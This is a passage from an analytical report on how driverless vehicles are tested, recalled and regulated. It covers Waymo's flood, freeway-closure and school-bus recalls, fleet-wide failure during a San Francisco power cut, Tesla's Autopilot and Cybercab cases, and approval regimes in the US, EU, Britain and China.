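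More test miles would have been an inefficient way to find this problem, since test drivers seldom meet a flooded road and have good reason to avoid one. Engineers could have found it in simulation, using a scenario with possibly impassable water on a faster road and a rule that the car must stop. Because the car had already detected the water, they didn't need to model how water scatters laser pulses or lifts a car. They could have checked the same decision in a real car on a closed course with a flooded stretch. Flash floods are common in central Texas, so a list of local hazards should have led to both tests.

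Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might let a vehicle drive onto a flooded road. As an interim remedy, it changed its maps and restricted when and where its cars could drive in weather that might flood higher-speed roads. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May and required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

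The interim restrictions failed later that month in Atlanta, where a sudden storm trapped an empty Waymo car. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the water rose before the National Weather Service issued an alert and before Waymo's other triggers took effect. Waymo suspended service in the city and was still working on further software changes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

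Waymo could have tested the restrictions without driving, by comparing the times of past floods and alerts and counting how often the flooding began before the alert. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked Waymo what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road, but Waymo did not answer. Weather restrictions would not help in that case, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop. A passenger also told the newspaper that her taxi got stuck while pulling over into a flooded church car park. Developers therefore need to test both whether a car stops and whether it stops in a safe place.

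### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Years of driving on city streets were limited preparation for freeways. A car braking at 5 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 mph but 84 metres from 65 mph. On a freeway, it therefore has to recognise a closure much earlier, and stopping in a lane can itself be dangerous.

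On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

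The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could have checked its cars' upcoming routes against the road agency's schedule. It could also have staged a closed ramp on a test course. The Bay Area failure may have been harder to find, because a car that avoids cones when they are the only hazard might still drive between them to avoid something else. Engineers would have to test hazards in combination. With 20 kinds of hazard, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing each pair at five speeds, in four kinds of light and with five arrangements of cones would take 19,000 scenarios, which is impractical on a test course but manageable in a simulator.

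Waymo's remedy, which all its driverless cars had received by 29 June, included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds near them and a higher priority for avoiding them. Changing priorities can break behaviour that used to work. For example, software that is more reluctant to cross a line of cones may respond worse when debris blocks the only open lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect from an earlier update, which caused cars that had stopped for school buses to set off again too soon.

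Developers look for such side effects with regression testing, which means rerunning old scenarios on each new version. This works well for failures they have already seen. But if an update introduces an error that affects one in every 100,000 situations, a random set of 10,000 test scenarios would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes, according to Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. California barred the company from its freeways from 11 November, citing the risk to construction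 workers, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

Testing the new software on scenarios copied from the May entries could show that it handled those arrangements of cones. To support the broader claim that the software avoided closed lanes, Waymo would also have needed to test it on closures its engineers had not used while writing the fix, preferably from cities and contractors that lay out sites differently.

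### Failures across a whole fleet

The seven cars that entered construction on 18 May ran the same kind of software, so a scene that caused an error in one was likely to cause the same error in the others. The Poisson intervals used for crash rates assume independent events, so they would be too narrow for a cluster like this. Shared support staff can also cause cars to fail together, even when each car behaves as designed.

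On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog that added to congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

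Waymo told state regulators that the 829 cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that firefighters going to the burning substation had to move another out of the way. It also reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and that one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on, but people had to retrieve 63 cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

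A small change in the cars' behaviour can overwhelm remote assistance. Suppose, using invented figures, that 800 cars each reach a dark traffic signal every two minutes, and that 20 assistants can each answer three requests a minute.

- If cars ask for help at 5% of signals, they send 20 requests a minute. The assistants can answer 60, so hardly anyone waits.
- If cars ask at 20% of signals, they send 80 requests a minute and a queue forms. It grows until about 200 cars are standing still. The other 600 then send 60 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer, and each stopped car waits more than three minutes.

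Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this problem, because the assistant would answer immediately and the car would drive on. Waymo could have found it by simulating requests from the whole fleet and sending them to its actual staff in a drill. A realistic simulation would also need to include the traffic jams. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order, which they could not do by answering each car separately.

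Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, which helps explain why tests of the cars had not prevented it. But the software determined how often the cars requested help, and Waymo responded partly by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A test of the fleet therefore has to include the cars, the assistants and the hotline together.

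Before the power cut, during an emergency on 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers had already called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response. After the power cut, the city asked state regulators to require companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test them with public agencies, first in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had adjusted its driving software and trained more hotline staff for emergencies, but it would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published national figures the month before. Even with that ratio, the city could not work out how large a power cut the fleet could handle without also knowing how often cars request help and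 how quickly assistants answer.

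## Checking whether a software fix worked

When a recall requires a dealer visit, many owners never go, so regulators track how many vehicles get the repair. Waymo can update its whole fleet in days, but checking whether the repair works is harder. Its school bus recall is the most fully documented example.

### From complaint to recall query

A defect investigation usually begins with owners' complaints, crash reports or news coverage. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for records and looks for similar incidents. The next stage is an engineering analysis, in which investigators test vehicles and study the suspected fault in more depth. If they find a defect, they ask the manufacturer for a recall. NHTSA can ultimately order one, but manufacturers usually agree before it does, and they can file a recall at any stage.

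A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must send NHTSA a recall report within five working days. The report identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and the remedy, and explains how the company found the problem. NHTSA acknowledges the report but does not test every remedy before drivers rely on it.

If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and the recall covered enough vehicles. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. After its review, the agency closes the query or presses for a new or wider recall.

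### The school bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a news report about the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

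Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo said the cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on to get out of the way.

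Waymo's engineers found this cause in October while analysing a rise in school bus incidents. They changed the software so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. Waymo installed the fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule.

In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, lawyers for Austin's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November telling the district that updates were in place. In one of those, a Waymo drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours until it could guarantee that its cars would obey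 the law.

Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* says the 19 violations occurred between 19 August and 14 November. The last was three days before the update reached every car.

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo agreed to a recall but considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished updating them. By contrast, it filed its flood and construction-zone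 recalls while still developing the final remedies.

Violations after 17 November are much stronger evidence. The district told Reuters about one on 1 December, in a story reposted by the AI Incident Database. On 19 December a Waymo drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

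### Causes that the fix left in place

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had described in its recall. The car stopped for the school bus but drove on after a remote assistant wrongly told it that the bus was not signalling. Changing the software to keep the car stopped for a signalling bus does not prevent violations with this cause.

The Austin district's transport director told School Transportation News that some Waymos had not stopped before reaching the bus, whereas the recall concerned cars that were "stopped or stopping". The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns. This suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the buses' signals,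 although Waymo has not publicly explained each violation.

The dates and totals also suggest more than one cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine Waymo violations since May 2025, three months before the faulty release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the same date. Some of the other seven may have produced no citation, or none that Waymo knew of, but something else may also have caused them.

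Waymo's cars could therefore have kept passing school buses even if Waymo had completely fixed the error it identified. How broadly NHTSA defines the defect affects the legal consequence, but not the danger to a child crossing the road. If the defect is a car driving on before the bus has retracted its stop arm, the January violation is a recurrence and the remedy was inadequate. If the defect is the software wrongly determining that the car is blocking the bus, the January violation had another cause and may require another recall.

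The NTSB is investigating the Austin violations and has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the agency has since added a 25 March violation to the investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA moved to a recall query, RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

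Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate how the rate changed.

### Rates before and after the fix

Even if most incidents happened after the fix, the fix did not necessarily make the cars worse. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, but NHTSA opened its query almost a year later. If, to use invented figures, there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.

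Illegal passes of school buses are better measured per encounter with a stopped bus than per mile driven, because most miles include no such encounter. Waymo's 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November, just over seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is about 0.8 citations per million miles. This rate would fall sharply every July, when most schools are closed, even if the software never changed.

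The better denominator is encounters with stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for each vehicle's number of these encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Peña has said publicly only that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", which may include buses that are moving or have their lights off. If there were 5,000 encounters a week with stopped buses, the 12 citations would be about one per 3,000 encounters. The Poisson limits for a count of 12 are 6.2 and 21, so allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from one in 5,900 to one in 1,700.

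Austin's violations show how much school holidays can distort a comparison. There were 19 violations in about 12.5 weeks before the fix and five in the 8.3 weeks from 17 November to 14 January, but schools were closed for roughly three of those 8.3 weeks. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical case in which Waymo also had 25% more cars in Austin after the fix.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
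|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per calendar week | 1.5 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Violations per school week | 1.5 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Violations per school week, adjusted for a 25% larger fleet | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50% |

Even the 38% drop could be due to chance. If the fix had changed nothing, each of the 24 violations would have had about a 30% chance of occurring in the later period, which contained 5.3 of the 17.8 school weeks. The chance of five or fewer occurring in that period would then have been about 23%. By mid-January, the Austin figures were not enough to establish an improvement, but they did show that violations had continued after the fix.

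Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026). Koopman (2026) objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a large improvement is easier to achieve from a very poor start. A 50% reduction can still leave too many violations for the cars to operate near schools.

Fleet growth can hide an improvement. Waymo drove about two million miles a week in October 2025 and almost four million a week the following spring. If the risk per encounter had halved while the number of encounters doubled, the number of violations would have stayed the same.

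Adding cameras to buses can also hide an improvement. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and The Verge notes that this probably helps explain why most known violations happened there. Suppose that in another city, cars illegally pass buses 100 times a month and 40% of buses have cameras, so the district records 40 violations. If a fix halves the true number to 50 while cameras are added to every bus, the district will record 50, and the fix will appear to have made things worse.

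The same cameras also record human drivers. If human violations fell by the same proportion as Waymo's over the winter, holidays or cameras would be a likelier explanation than Waymo's software. Comparing the two groups week by week would remove much of the distortion from these factors, though researchers would still have to adjust for the growth of Waymo's fleet.

Human drivers' violations are a less convincing excuse for Waymo's. *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* (Harris, 2026) reports that about 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses between mid-August and 10 February, and that 25 of the vehicles, or 0.3%, were Waymos. Peña has said he is confident that Waymo performs better than human drivers around school buses, but in Austin this would be true only if Waymos made up more than 0.3% of the traffic that met stopped buses.

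### How many clean encounters are enough

The 3/n rule for crash-free miles also works for encounters without a violation. If the old rate was one violation in 3,000 encounters, Waymo would need the following numbers of violation-free encounters to support claims of different strength.

| Claim | New rate | Clean encounters | School weeks at 5,000 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | Below 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 | About 2 |
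| Ten times better | Below 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 | 18 |
| A hundred times better | Below 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 | 180 |

A single violation would raise the number of encounters needed to support the second claim from 90,000 to about 142,000. The encounters also need to be varied, because 90,000 encounters with ordinary buses would reveal little about an unusual light pattern that confuses every car.

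With numbers like these, a staged test can't show whether the fix worked. In December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. If the cars approached the buses 200 times, with a one in 3,000 chance of a violation each time, they would complete all 200 approaches without a violation about 94% of the time. Such a test is useful for recording how the sensors register different buses' lights, but it is of little use for measuring a rare failure. The district recorded two or three more violations after the test.

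Waymo's claim of no citations since March is much stronger evidence. Austin had about 20 weeks of school between the start of April and early November 2026. Even at the lower rate of 0.9 a week that followed the November fix, the district would have recorded about 19 violations. It is practically impossible that there were none by luck, so if police were still reviewing the footage and issuing citations as before, Waymo's cars had improved a great deal in Austin.

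The claim is harder to judge where buses have no cameras, because a car can pass a stopped bus without anybody issuing a citation. NHTSA's information request covers more than citations, including any allegation that a Waymo passed a bus that was loading, unloading or preparing to do so. Waymo's cars have their own cameras, so the company could publish how many stopped buses they met and how many they passed, with the software version for each. It could also separate cars that never stopped from cars that stopped and then drove on, which would help show which causes remained.

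The claim also does not show that the November fix worked. Waymo kept changing its software after that fix, and Peña told the Senate hearing that it had already added some further fixes. NHTSA may therefore find the recall remedy inadequate even if Waymo's cars now stop reliably for school buses.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Fixing Tesla's Autopilot through a recall was harder, because the remedy had to change how human drivers behaved. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped on or beside the road. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 and set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, which left 467.

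In 211 of those crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 cases, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's attention checks were too weak for a system that allowed drivers to do so much.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The software update made visual warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, outside motorways. It also suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. But drivers could still use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for, as the driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* had done.

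When NHTSA closed the engineering analysis in April 2024, it opened a recall query, RQ24009. Cars with the update had crashed, and NHTSA's preliminary tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. By early May, NHTSA had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars.

The 20 crashes after the update happened in less than five months, or about four a month. The earlier 467 happened over more than five and a half years, or about seven a month. This 40% drop does not measure the update's effect, because investigators had filtered the earlier crashes and had not yet heard about all the later ones, and the number of Teslas on the road had changed. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of crash per mile driven with Autopilot engaged, before and after the update.

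NHTSA could test part of the remedy without waiting for crashes. Tesla's update was meant to reduce crashes by making drivers more attentive. Researchers could measure attentiveness directly by comparing how long drivers look away from the road, and how soon they brake for a stopped vehicle, with and without the update. If the update changed neither, a fall in crashes would probably have another explanation. If it made drivers look up more often but they still reacted too late, warnings alone would not be enough.

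Tesla could also compare cars that had received the update with cars that had not yet, during the same weeks. Both groups would have the same weather and holidays, so the comparison would be fair if the order of the updates had nothing to do with drivers' risk. Waymo also installed its school bus fix in stages, but over only 12 days. Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week implies two or three in that time, far too few to compare.

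Each recall removed or reduced one cause of a hazard but left others. Waymo corrected a mistaken judgement about blocking buses, but its cars could still fail to stop or receive a wrong answer from a remote assistant. Tesla strengthened its warnings, but Autopilot still relied on a person to watch software that seldom needed correcting. A regulator that checks only whether the company installed the promised update can miss the remaining causes.

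NHTSA has also asked why Tesla released other updates that seemed to address the same problem without including them in the recall. Waymo's later school bus changes raise a similar question, because a recall report that describes only the first fix does not explain what finally worked. NHTSA's Tesla query was still open in October 2025, 18 months after it began.

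## Deciding whether driverless vehicles may operate

Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers while NHTSA investigated how they behaved around school buses. No federal authority had approved their software before they entered service or issued a licence that it could suspend. Some US states require a permit, and many other countries require approval before driverless cars may operate.

| System | What the company provides | Who judges it | How operation stops |
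|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Its own declaration that the vehicle meets federal standards | The company, with possible checks by NHTSA later | Recall, penalties or court action |
| California | A permit application covering the vehicle, its testing and its operating conditions | The state's DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | The DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
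| European Union | Safety documents, and a vehicle for testing | A national approval authority | The authority orders corrections or withdraws approval |
| Great Britain | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary | The government suspends or withdraws authorisation |
| China | Test results and a safety assessment, followed by a limited trial | National ministries and city governments | The authorities suspend the trial or permit |

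### Self-certification and state permits

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) cover areas including brakes, lights, mirrors and crash protection. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets these standards. Most other countries require clearance before a new model is launched (Claims Journal, *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe*, 2026).

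None of the federal standards tests how well software drives. A driverless taxi with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals can meet them all even if it drives past stopped school buses. NHTSA can act against bad driving by treating it as a safety defect, but it first needs evidence, which usually comes from vehicles already driving on public roads.

States decide who may drive on their roads, and some use that power to license driverless fleets. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. To serve the public, a company must carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, define its operational design domain and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with its cars. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk, as it did with Cruise.

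Requiring a permit proved useful in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after a federal recall had failed to keep them out of closed freeway lanes. Because Waymo needed the state's permission to operate, California could act within two days of the last reported entries into closed lanes and leave the company's city service running.

Requiring permission can also keep a service off the road for reasons other than safety. In Washington, D.C., council members delayed a vote on allowing driverless services amid a debate about job losses as well as public safety, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026).

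### Approval first: Europe, Britain and China

Under type approval, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The EU extended type approval to driverless vehicles in 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The manufacturer documents the system's design, its hazards and how the system handles them. The national authority, usually with the help of a testing organisation, audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the vehicle on a track and on roads. The manufacturer must keep reporting safety problems after approval.

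EU member states decide where approved driverless vehicles may operate, so an approval does not entitle a company to run a taxi service anywhere in the EU. The 2022 rules initially limited each type to 1,500 cars per year. If an approved vehicle proves dangerous, authorities can withdraw the approval or order the manufacturer to correct the vehicle, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

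Many of the technical rules come from the United Nations, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. UN negotiators then drafted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems, for adoption in June 2026. It combines a safety case with an audit of the company, physical tests and monitoring in service. The United States and China are outside the 1958 agreement, so the negotiators also prepared a parallel text that such countries can turn into national rules.

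Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than most laws in defining how safe automated vehicles must be. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the one used in most crash-rate comparisons, which is the average driver. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall.

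The Act also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding while the car is driving itself. If nobody aboard is ready to take over, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The government can fine a company or suspend its authorisation, and withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. There is therefore little or no evidence of how well the Act's sanctions work.

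China approves both the vehicle and the place where it operates. Under a national pilot scheme announced in November 2023, a carmaker and a fleet operator apply together with the support of a city. The vehicle must pass tests and a safety assessment before it enters a limited trial on public roads. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, one for specified roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

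Chinese robotaxi services also need city permits. Guidance from the transport ministry in December 2023 requires at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. NHTSA's standards set no ratio. Waymo had one remote assistant for every 43 vehicles, though its assistants do a different job from China's safety officers. A minimum staffing level addresses a weakness that became obvious in San Francisco's power cut, but China's ratio may be needlessly expensive in normal traffic.

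### Zoox asked, Tesla certified

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with two rows of seats that face each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox certified an earlier version itself in 2022, and NHTSA investigated that certification until August 2025, when the agency allowed the vehicles on the road for demonstrations. Zoox then sought permission to run a commercial service.

On 29 July 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for robotaxis without human controls, the first such exemption for a paid robotaxi service. Under the terms described in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* (Roy, 2026), Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years but may not sell any to the public. It must send NHTSA extra reports on crashes and on vehicles that stop where they should not, and the agency will adjust the conditions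 according to how the vehicles behave.

To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find the vehicle as safe as one that met the standards it was waiving. That finding mostly concerns equipment. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Roy that the vehicle's systems exceeded the required performance, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the software would "operate appropriately". NHTSA can use the extra reports to check this.

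Tesla took a different approach with its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 it began a commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified the car as meeting all applicable standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the technical basis for the certification and how much it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply.

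On 10 September NHTSA followed with a special order containing 21 requests. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had to answer under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. Lambert expects Tesla to argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car that has none.

That argument is reasonable for mirrors, which are useless if nobody looks into them, but much weaker for the brakes. The braking standard requires "a foot control", and NHTSA reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance with that provision without one. The agency has also proposed removing the requirement for driverless cars, which suggests it thinks the requirement applies to them now. The missing steering wheel is less of a problem because, according to Morrison, the standards refer to one only indirectly.

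NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026). Federal law prohibits companies from disabling required safety equipment. The agency has not accused Tesla of doing this. It also demanded any test or analysis that pointed to a violation, including any that Tesla considered invalid.

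Tesla asked for eight more weeks to respond, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of Tesla's response is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Some test data may deserve protection, but it is hard to see why a legal argument about which standards apply would be a trade secret. Without that argument, the public cannot assess the certification.

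At least until NHTSA reaches a decision, Tesla has more freedom than Zoox, because a company that certifies its own car avoids the limits on numbers, the ban on sales and the extra reports. As Stan (2026) rightly points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, self-certification is the normal US procedure, not a shortcut that Tesla invented. In October, Tesla said it planned to expand the Cybercab service to Dallas in November and to start selling the cars to customers by the end of 2026.

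If NHTSA finds a violation, Tesla would have to recall the cars, and a software update would not be enough because they lack a brake pedal. Tesla could fit pedals, apply for an exemption, or try to persuade the agency that the violation does not affect safety. The problem could also disappear if NHTSA drops the pedal rule first.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Most complaints about driverless taxis concern their driving, not their equipment, which is the subject of the Cybercab examination. On 8 July 2026 Morrison wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking crews and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

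Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from the safety standard ISO 21448. Under this term, such behaviour counts as a fault in the vehicle even if the software works as its developers intended. NHTSA could use the same reasoning to seek a recall.

The letter was a weak measure. It named no companies or incidents, and NHTSA's immediate next step was to arrange meetings with developers by the end of July. No federal performance test existed that a car had to pass at a fire scene, so NHTSA had no standard to enforce. State permits had not solved the problem either. California already required companies to write plans for dealing with emergency crews, yet Waymo's cars obstructed crews during San Francisco's power cut, so a regulator that accepts a written plan also needs to test whether it works.

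Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on 28 July that would create standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter crews at fires, crashes and road closures (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). San Francisco's leaders support it (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*). Mullin's bill would deal with one known failure. A broader House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case, which would involve looking for unknown failures. It would also let far more vehicles onto the road by raising the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year.

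### Rules for equipment and rules for driving

NHTSA is trying to fill the gap in its standards while removing requirements that make little sense without a driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, although NHTSA would test them differently. Under the existing standard, a car must be able to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. That test shows whether the brakes work once the software applies them, but not whether the software would detect a child.

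NHTSA plans separate rules on driving competence. In July, Morrison said the agency would ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an automated vehicle should have, and then develop tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September, promises the first federal standards for how competently automated vehicles drive.

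The rules on equipment are further along. By September NHTSA had begun eight rulemakings in a year, including ones on brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, and existing standards remain in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). Removing a mirror from a driverless car does no harm in itself, but a company like Zoox accepts limits and extra reporting because it needs an exemption from the current standards. Once those standards change, it will no longer need one. If NHTSA finishes the rulemakings before it has a driving test to use instead of exemptions, it will lose that influence over new fleets.

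The test will be hard to write because self-certification requires a clear pass or fail. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, but a developer can tune its software to a published test. European and British authorities can instead use their judgement, for example to reject a safety case that overlooks an obvious hazard. This makes it harder for developers to pass by tuning their software, but it is slower and less predictable, and it depends on examiners who understand the software.

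### Weighing delay against early failures

The argument against strict approval is that delay can also injure people. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, and its own cars have 0.01. At those rates, over the 200 million miles that Waymo's fleet now drives in roughly a year, human drivers would have 42 such crashes and Waymo's cars would have 2. Keeping an equally safe fleet of that size off the road for a year would therefore lead to about 40 more serious crashes, if people drove those miles themselves.

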